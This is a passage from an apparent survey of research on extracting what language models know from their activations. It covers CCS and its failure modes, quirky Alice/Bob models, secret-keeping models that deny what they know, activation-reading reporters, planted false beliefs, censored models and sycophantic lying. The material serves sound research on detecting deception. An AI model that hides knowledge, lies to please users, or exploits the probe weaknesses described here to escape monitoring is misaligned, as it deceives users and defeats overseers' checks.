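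The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, and for a consistent probe this leaves the loss unchanged. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "Yes".

In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues calculate the accuracy both ways and keep the higher figure. This step uses the test labels and prevents any score from falling below 50%. On a test set of 400 questions, coin flips would average about 52%.

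A few labeled questions could determine the sign instead. If a probe sorts 71% of questions correctly, one labeled question gives the right sign 71% of the time, and a majority vote over nine does so about 91% of the time. But if people can label only easy questions, this helps only when the probe's direction has the same relation to truth on the hard ones.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, provided the model can handle "and" and "or". Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth, one statement is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement is therefore the false group.

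### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2021 on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, choosing the topic of a text, picking the more plausible ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. They compared their method with zero-shot answering, in which the model sees no solved examples and the answer it gives the higher probability is taken as its answer. They calibrated these answers by setting the threshold so that half fell on each side, which suits their balanced datasets.

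| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat zero-shot answering by four percentage points, but more than half of that gain came from T5. CCS also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answering. The labeled probes did much better than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

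Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that telescopes work by reflecting beams emitted by the eye. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model knows better than it answers. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS was robust on the encoder's activations, but its accuracy on the decoder's fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, similar to the drop in the accuracy of the model's answers.

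Another test gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's outputs. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words and gave it Amazon reviews with no words hidden, so its outputs had little reason to be informative. CCS classified the reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the outputs. However, the task was to tell whether a review was positive, so a probe could succeed by detecting sentiment without any general representation of truth.

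### Any yes/no feature fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss and gives the same answers as h.

For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit and 0 otherwise:

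| Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Are whales fish? | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

For the question about cats, the consistency loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(0, 1)² = 0. For the last sum, they are [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and min(1, 0)² = 0. The same calculations apply to the other two questions. The loss is therefore zero on all four questions, yet the probe gets half of the answers wrong, and reversing its sign doesn't help.

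The test with "and" and "or" would expose this feature. Joining the statement about cats to the one about 237 produces a text with a digit whichever word is used, so the probe puts both combinations in the same group, even though one is true and the other false. But the test would not expose a feature that follows the beliefs of some consistent person, because such a person also rejects the "and" statement and accepts the "or" statement.

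A second theorem covers probes that don't reach zero loss. It uses a corrected confidence loss, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))², because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Given any probe and any rule g, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives the same answers as g. This second probe replaces p with 1 − p on both texts of every pair where the original probe disagrees with g. The consistency loss is the square of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, and the replacement only changes the sign of the expression being squared. The corrected confidence loss also stays the same, since it already includes both p and 1 − p. The missing sign is the special case in which g reverses every answer of the original probe.

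The two theorems show that the CCS loss doesn't favor truth over other features, so if CCS finds truth, the explanation must lie in the model's activations or the training procedure. They don't show that CCS will find the wrong feature in practice, because the constructed probes may not be linear and training may not reach them.

### Distracting words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues next tested which feature CCS finds in practice. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5, one trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that do not use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

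In their simplest experiment, the researchers tested whether the methods could classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS results fell into two groups depending on the random seed, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected, although some of its CCS probes also picked up the added word.

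A more realistic version of the experiment added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". Her opinion was random, so it was unrelated to the review. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to classify the reviews. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla, while with the instruction-trained T5 it took several emphatic repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may just detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs.

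In the experiment with a simulated character, the task was to choose the topic of a text. The prompt contained solved examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, but it did not include her opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give for companies and the right answer for other topics. The remaining probes mostly gave the right answer, as did PCA and k-means. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, so the same activations and the same loss produced some probes that appeared to detect truth and others that detected what Alice would answer.

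Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answer was still readable from the activations, even though another feature was more prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency checks to remove crude distractors such as "Banana", but not simulated beliefs. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. They also discuss a more hopeful view, which they attribute to Burns, that only a few features may behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. The disagreement is partly about how many such features a model contains, which these experiments don't measure. Even with a short list, researchers would need a way to recognise which feature represents the model's own knowledge.

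### How a distractor wins, and how clustering removes it

Both texts of a pair contain "Banana", so it is not obvious how the word can distract CCS. A feature with the same value in both texts raises or lowers both scores together, which violates consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that a combination of features is responsible, citing evidence that language models represent whether two features match as well as the individual features.

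Suppose each activation consists of three numbers:

- t, which is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false
- 3m, where m is 1 for "Banana" with "Yes" or "Shed" with "No", and −1 for the other two combinations
- f, which is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed"

| Added word and correct answer | "Yes" text | "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana, Yes | (1, 3, 1) | (−1, −3, 1) |
| Banana, No | (−1, 3, 1) | (1, −3, 1) |
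| Shed, Yes | (1, −3, −1) | (−1, 3, −1) |
| Shed, No | (−1, −3, −1) | (1, 3, −1) |

The "Yes" activations average to zero, as do the "No" activations, so ordinary normalisation changes nothing. A probe that reads t scores the two texts of each pair 1 and −1, and answers correctly. A probe that reads 3m scores them 3 and −3, and answers "Yes" to every "Banana" question and "No" to every "Shed" question. Both probes are perfectly consistent, but the distractor probe is more confident, so its loss is lower (0.002 per pair, compared with 0.072). PCA also picks the distractor, because the two texts of each pair differ three times as much in 3m as in t.

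Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, has three steps:

1. Average the two activations of each pair. In the example this leaves (0, 0, f), because the other two numbers cancel.
2. Cluster the pairs by these averages, which here separates "Banana" from "Shed" without using the answers.
3. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster.

In the "Banana" cluster, the average "Yes" activation is (0, 3, 1). Subtracting it from the activations of the two "Yes" texts leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so only the truth component remains. The same happens to the other texts. This works only if each cluster contains some questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and some whose correct answer is "No". If the correct answer to every "Banana" question were "Yes", the subtraction would remove the truth component as well.

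The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. They repeated the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, and varied the instructions in the prompt. In the "professor" instructions, they told the model to answer as Professor Smith, who is careful and does not fall for common myths.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Logistic regression with labels |
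|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain instructions | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| "Professor" instructions | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering removes most of the damage from random words. When the prompt contains Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but hardly helps PCA, and it barely changes the effect of the instructions. Laurito and colleagues attribute that effect to the model simulating a more knowledgeable agent. But the labeled probe is equally accurate with either set of instructions, which also fits the simpler explanation that the answer is equally readable in both cases but more prominent after the "professor" instructions.

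The replication also weakens the original criticism somewhat. Stated opinions affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on Mistral few CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion. The result with the anti-capitalist Alice did not replicate on any of the three models tested, and CCS remained accurate with either form of normalisation. How easily CCS fails therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt.

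### What the consistency term contributes

If truth is the most prominent contrast in a model's activations, a method that looks for the most prominent contrast, such as PCA, will find it without a consistency requirement. In the original experiments, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They conclude that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency requirement.

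Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the terms of the CCS loss by removing each in turn. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well (87% to 100% accuracy). Accuracy was still 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, which expresses the logical idea behind the method.

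The confidence term was meant to prevent the solution in which every probability is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem found that it also steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. When they removed the term and blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, accuracy did not recover. Without the term, the probe can settle on a direction with almost no variation, where all probabilities are close to 0.5 and the two in each pair therefore add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean.

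However, finding the direction of greatest variance is not always enough. When the researchers read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA was 51% to 56% accurate on number comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe was 92% to 98% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong as a general claim, although it holds for many of the settings they studied.

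Schouten and Bloem propose a replacement that measures consistency relative to variance. For a direction w, let u and v be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. If w separates the pairs well, u and v have opposite signs and their product is strongly negative. One version finds the w of length 1 that minimizes the sum of u·v over all pairs. Another divides this sum by the sum of u² + v², so that high variance alone does not favor a direction. Both reduce to eigenvalue problems, which standard linear algebra solves exactly without a random start.

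This removes the dependence on the random seed, which can be severe. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 CCS probes ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy. The two new versions reached 82% and 73%. Neither version resolves the ambiguity about which feature is truth. In the "Banana" example, the version without division still finds the distractor, and the version with division cannot separate it from truth because both are perfectly consistent.

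The method ranks all directions by how well they separate the pairs. The dataset has probably isolated a single feature if only one direction stands out, and probably not if several do. On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant. The next one predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe, but confirming that it was the right direction required labels.

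### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on plain factual statements are good. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), CCS averages 82% accuracy over 12 datasets of true and false statements, half of them negated, when tested on topics left out of the fitting data. Schouten and Bloem's median probes reach 99% or more on city locations, translations and number comparisons when they read the answer token. Accuracy is close to chance on harder tasks, at 55% for COPA and 50% for RTE, another dataset about what follows from a sentence.

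The CCS loss trains a probe to be consistent across the endings "Yes" and "No", but not across a sentence and its negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test consistency under negation with pairs of harmful and safe statements, many of which differ only by the word "not". They add both endings to each statement and measure whether the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both.

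Researchers fitted CCS probes at every layer of 16 models. In models with at least two billion parameters, the probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the consistency measures far more than rephrasing did, so in the larger models the probes responded to negation and not just to an extra word. However, the statements differed in harmfulness rather than truth, so a probe could pass this test by tracking social disapproval.

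*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding evaluation so far. It tests CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models under three conditions that are likely in real use but rare in standard tests.

Some of their datasets contain a prominent feature other than truth. When the prompt for a school-level maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model. For political statements, they asked whether each claim was factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political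 leaning better than the facts.

Other datasets are unbalanced. A developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples and cannot rebalance them without labels. When at least 99% of the command sequences used for fitting were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. A probe fitted on labeled number comparisons alone reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, so fitting on easy labels was not dependable either.

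On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the fitting data was correct. In that case every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the endings. Using only incorrect solutions should cause the same problem, but both methods then did as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

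The last difficulty is questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should give the value judgements middling scores. No label-free method gave the maths problems clearly more extreme scores than the value judgements, even when it ranked the maths solutions well. This is expected for CCS, because its confidence loss penalises uncertainty on every pair. In terms of algorithmic knowledge, the probe returns "Yes" or "No" where it should return "?".

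Canavan and colleagues also tried to repair the methods. They combined many unsupervised probes by a vote, added a loss on easy labeled questions to the CCS loss, and tested cluster normalisation on some of the data. Some combinations helped with some distractors, but none worked reliably. Only votes among PCA probes avoided the failure on political statements. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, so even these results relied on labels that a real user would not have.

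Methods that don't use probes have the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. To test its limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked for the better poem in each pair. The algorithm did no better than guessing. Nothing in the unlabeled data indicated that "better" meant "mentions the sun", and the model's concept of a good poem was different.

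Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures can go unnoticed. A label-free method is most useful where nobody can check the answers, such as when detecting whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people would miss. A probe that had learned the wrong feature would still give confident and consistent answers in that setting. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that have known answers but contain the same difficulties as the intended use.

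## Experiments on models with planted knowledge

The label on a test statement records whether the statement is true, not whether the model knows it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the knowledge themselves. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) so that it holds a particular piece of information or gives wrong answers in particular circumstances. Then they test whether a probe or a reporter recovers knowledge that is missing from the model's outputs.

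These experiments come closest to measuring implicit knowledge directly. Normally nobody can list all the situations compatible with a model's local state, but here researchers create the situations themselves. For example, they might train one copy of a model to treat its user as a woman and another to treat its user as a man. The copies have different weights, so within this small set of situations each copy's local state determines the user's gender.

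### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the model judges whether an equation is true. Bob accepts an equation only if the first digit of the result is one too high:

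| Equation | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 63 + 24 = 87 | True | False |
| 63 + 24 = 97 | False | True |
| 63 + 24 = 82 | False | False |

The researchers combined twelve datasets with eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters to make 96 "quirky" models. Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes, such as placing a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, or calling a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Much of the factual knowledge, like where cities are, presumably comes from the models' original training. The fine-tuning mainly plants a link between each name and a way of answering.

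The model outputs the correct answer on Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted to them may learn to track either the correct answer or the model's output. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts distinguishes the two. These prompts correspond to the scenes that the evaluator could not label in the vault example, except that here the researchers have the labels. The researchers also rank each dataset's questions by difficulty, for instance by the size of the smaller number in a sum. For a stricter test, they fit a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and apply it to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

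### How much the probes recover

Mallen and colleagues place each result between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe fitted to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted and tested on Alice's prompts. A method's result is the share of the gap it recovers:

(probe AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On the stricter test the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reaches 0.79, about three quarters of the way up.

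The researchers compared seven linear methods. Linear discriminant analysis, the only one not yet introduced, resembles the difference of means but corrects for how much the activations vary in each direction. The first three methods in the table use activations from the end of the prompt, before any answer, and the other four use contrast pairs.

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
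|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component analysis | 66% | 54% |

Every method recovered more than half of the gap on both tests, so the correct answer usually stays readable in these models when they output a wrong one. The averages include some uninformative datasets. For example, the models barely learned Bob's errors about book authors, so the floor and the ceiling were almost equal and the share of the gap recovered on that dataset is meaningless.

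CCS and PCA need no labels, so researchers can fit them on the hard questions too. But when Mallen and colleagues fitted them on all questions under both names, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA, possibly because "Alice" and "Bob" then vary within the fitting data, as "Banana" and "Shed" did in the earlier experiments. Both methods were also sensitive to wording. With Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt format with a mixture of formats reduced the share from 67% to −1% for CCS and from 59% to 6% for PCA, while logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%.

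The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of probing method. Early layers carried little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers mostly continued to track the correct answer under Bob's name, but in later layers some of the labeled probes switched to the answer the model was about to give. Someone with only Alice's labels can't detect this switch, so the researchers needed a way to choose a layer using only Alice's data. They took the earliest layer whose AUROC margin above 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. For example, if the best layer's AUROC is 0.90, the rule picks the first layer at or above 0.88. CCS and PCA rarely switched to the model's output at any layer, which partly makes up for their lower accuracy.

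Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without determining the correct ones, an approach similar to ARC's anomaly detection. They recorded how the probe scores from all layers vary together on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts with an unusual combination of scores. With the labeled probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95, averaged over datasets. The detector seems to have responded at least partly to how the model was answering, and not only to the name in the prompt, because the AUROC was lower, at 0.69 to 0.90, on the three datasets where the model behaved much the same under both names.

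### The correct answer or Alice's answer

Alice is always right in these experiments, so a probe that reads "what Alice would answer" gets the same scores as one that reads the truth. The researchers also ran the main test in reverse, fitting probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. Those probes did not follow the model's output either, which suggests that probes can read Bob's mistakes on Alice's prompts, just as they can read the truth on Bob's. The model may always represent both characters' answers, without marking either as its own view.

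So the experiments separate the truth from the model's output, but not from the opinion of a reliable character. They would need a third character to imitate the evaluator in the vault problem, because neither Alice nor Bob answers easy questions correctly and hard ones wrongly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that a model might never use a truth-tracking process, yet give true answers wherever people can check.

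### Models trained to keep a secret

Bob's prompts make a model give wrong answers, but nothing trains the model to hide what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models that use a piece of information and deny having it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never write the word itself.
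- The User Gender models give advice suited to a woman or to a man, and claim not to know the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction, such as "reply in Polish", that reaches it in an encoded form, and refuses to reveal the instruction.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they asked a Taboo model for hints about any word and counted how often it chose the secret one. All three families did about as well on such tasks as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. This check matters because a model's weights could determine the secret without the model ever using it.

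A small language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various tools, some of which read the activations. The logit lens, for example, converts the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. As a control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original model, which has no secret. There the tools did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from what fine-tuning had added, not from the prompt or the auditor's guesswork.

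Reading activations generally helped, but starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked better. Methods of this kind let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. On the Taboo models, almost nothing worked when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without retrieving its secret word, so the word often never appears in the activations. The word is still in the weights, which belong to the local state. The model therefore implicitly knows the word on every prompt, but a probe that reads only activations can find it on only some of them.

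### Language models that read activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, in which a language model answers any question about another model's activations. This is close to the reporter of the vault problem. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such reporters on a wider range of tasks. Their method works as follows:

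1. Run the target model on a prompt and record a series of activation vectors from one layer.
2. Give the reporter, a fine-tuned copy of the target's original model, a question preceded by one placeholder token for each vector.
3. After the reporter's second layer, add each recorded vector v to the activation h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. Let the reporter write its answer.

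The training data consisted of about a million examples. Some asked about hidden instructions given to the target, some were yes/no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded stretch of text. All the training activations came from the original model, but the researchers then applied the reporter to fine-tuned versions of that model, including the secret-keeping ones.

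The reporter named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three families, it at least matched the best methods that use only the model's text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the reporter often guesses because it was not trained to express uncertainty. As a knowledge algorithm, it therefore almost never returns "?".

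Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, addressed the guessing by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a Taboo task, the reporter was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The target knows its word in every trial, so the share of trials that end in a correct answer measures recall, which the filter lowers from about 47% to about 18%. Unlike a linear probe's output, a sampled answer varies randomly from one run to the next, so repetition can help, but ten samples that share a misreading of the activations will agree on the same wrong answer.

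They also found that part of the reporters' poor record comes from the threshold. When asked whether a target was flattering its user, the 2025 reporter almost always answered "No" and was right half of the time. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Better training data and activations from several layers raised the reporter's average result on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where chance is 0. But on a set of hard tasks about models' written reasoning, even reporters with extra training for those tasks did no better than simple linear probes.

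### Reading the state or guessing

A reporter is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can answer correctly without drawing on the target's state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reporter that received Llama 3.1 8B's activations averaged 64% over six kinds of question. The same Llama model, given only the text that the target had read, also averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68% and the reporter 61%.

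Withholding the text from the reporter doesn't solve the problem, because the activations contain most of it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction, which again averaged 64%. A reporter could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. Like a human simulator, it would then report what a reader of the prompt would conclude.

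Planted knowledge provides a better control. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of people whose names, favorite foods and home countries were all invented, so that the reporter could learn these details only from the activations. The targets learned the biographies, but the reporter got none of the questions right. This was a hard test, because the reporter had to produce made-up words it had never seen. When the invented people had real foods and countries, shuffled to remove any link with their names, it scored between 0% and 8%. Karvonen and colleagues' more broadly trained reporters did better on their own version of the shuffled test, scoring about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These reporters seem to recover some of the planted knowledge from the activations, but they miss most of it.

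Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, giving the biographies to the reporter but not to the target. The reporter should then have had nothing to report, but it gave details that matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. Either way, the answers came from the reporter and were unsound as statements about the target's knowledge. A linear probe is less prone to this error because it consists only of w and b and has no store of biographies.

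Bauer and colleagues build a similar control into the training data. They split a model's written reasoning in two, give the reporter activations from the first part, and ask it about the second part. Another language model writes the questions so that the text of the first part alone is unlikely to reveal the answers.

### Planted and natural knowledge

Whether these results apply to ordinary models depends on whether planted knowledge resembles the knowledge a model learns during its original training. There is good evidence that carelessly planted knowledge is too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, including some Taboo models. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few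 tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled its fine-tuning data. An automated investigator with access to such results was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models.

The likely cause is overfitting to data about a single topic. Mixing in unrelated text removes most of the trace, though some models then learn the planted material less well. Cywiński and colleagues had run into this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated data. Tools that read activations were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models, so they added ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-related ones. The quirky models' training data had no such addition, which is a reason to treat their high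 recovery rates with some caution.

Planted knowledge can also be more fragile than natural knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues' targets answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but were close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. A reporter may therefore score low on such targets because the target holds the fact poorly.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared planted and genuine knowledge directly in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, such as articles that assume cakes bake at 450°F. They then applied an ordinary truth probe, fitted on general-knowledge questions. For all but the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false. Every such "Yes" is unsound, because the probe was following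 what the model had come to believe, which was false.

A persuasive instruction in the prompt, without any training, had much the same effect on the probe, although the prompted models often gave up the claim when someone argued against it. An ordinary truth probe evidently cannot distinguish a settled belief from one the model adopts for a single conversation.

A stricter test did find differences. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not planted, and searched for one direction that separates true from false across all 60. They fitted the probe on 59 topics at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Because half the planted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim had been planted. It still identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data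 ended and three of the five about earlier recent events. Plausible planted claims can therefore be linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, at least for this kind of probe. Where the probe found a difference, the model may still have believed the claim, because the direction also responded to how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

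Another approach is to study models that already hide what they know. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese Qwen3 models, which their developers trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the facts. On 90 questions about such subjects, linear probes fitted on unrelated true and false statements detected false responses about as well as the censored model did when asked to judge its own responses, and close to as well as an uncensored model. This is encouraging for probes because no researcher had planted either the facts or the habit of hiding them. But the evidence about knowledge in any single case is weaker, because an occasional correct answer does not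 establish that the model had the fact available each time it gave a false one.

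## Transfer tests: probes used outside their training data

The probes in the censorship experiment had to work on material outside their training data. Most probes in practical use must do the same, because a probe is unnecessary for statements that already have labels.

Soundness covers every situation in which the agent uses the algorithm, whereas a test score describes only a sample of them. If the test statements come from the same collection as those used to fit the probe, a shortcut that works on one set usually works on the other, so a high score is weak evidence of soundness. The shortcut can fail when the distribution shifts, and a single "Yes" to a false statement refutes soundness for the wider set of situations. Passing a transfer test only extends the range over which the probe's reliability has been measured.

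### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The broadest transfer test so far comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

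The first four contain about 1,200 statements each. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Some of the false versions add "not", and others change a number or a name.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a multiple-choice science question to see which answer it would give by itself. They then asked again as a user who claims to be an expert and prefers a particular option. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and those switches count as lies. In the matching honest examples, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement.

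In expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then goes against the user's instruction, so the dataset labels it as a lie.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and logistic regression. Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95, and probes trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the other four. On the two lying datasets, their AUROC fell to about 0.55, close to chance.

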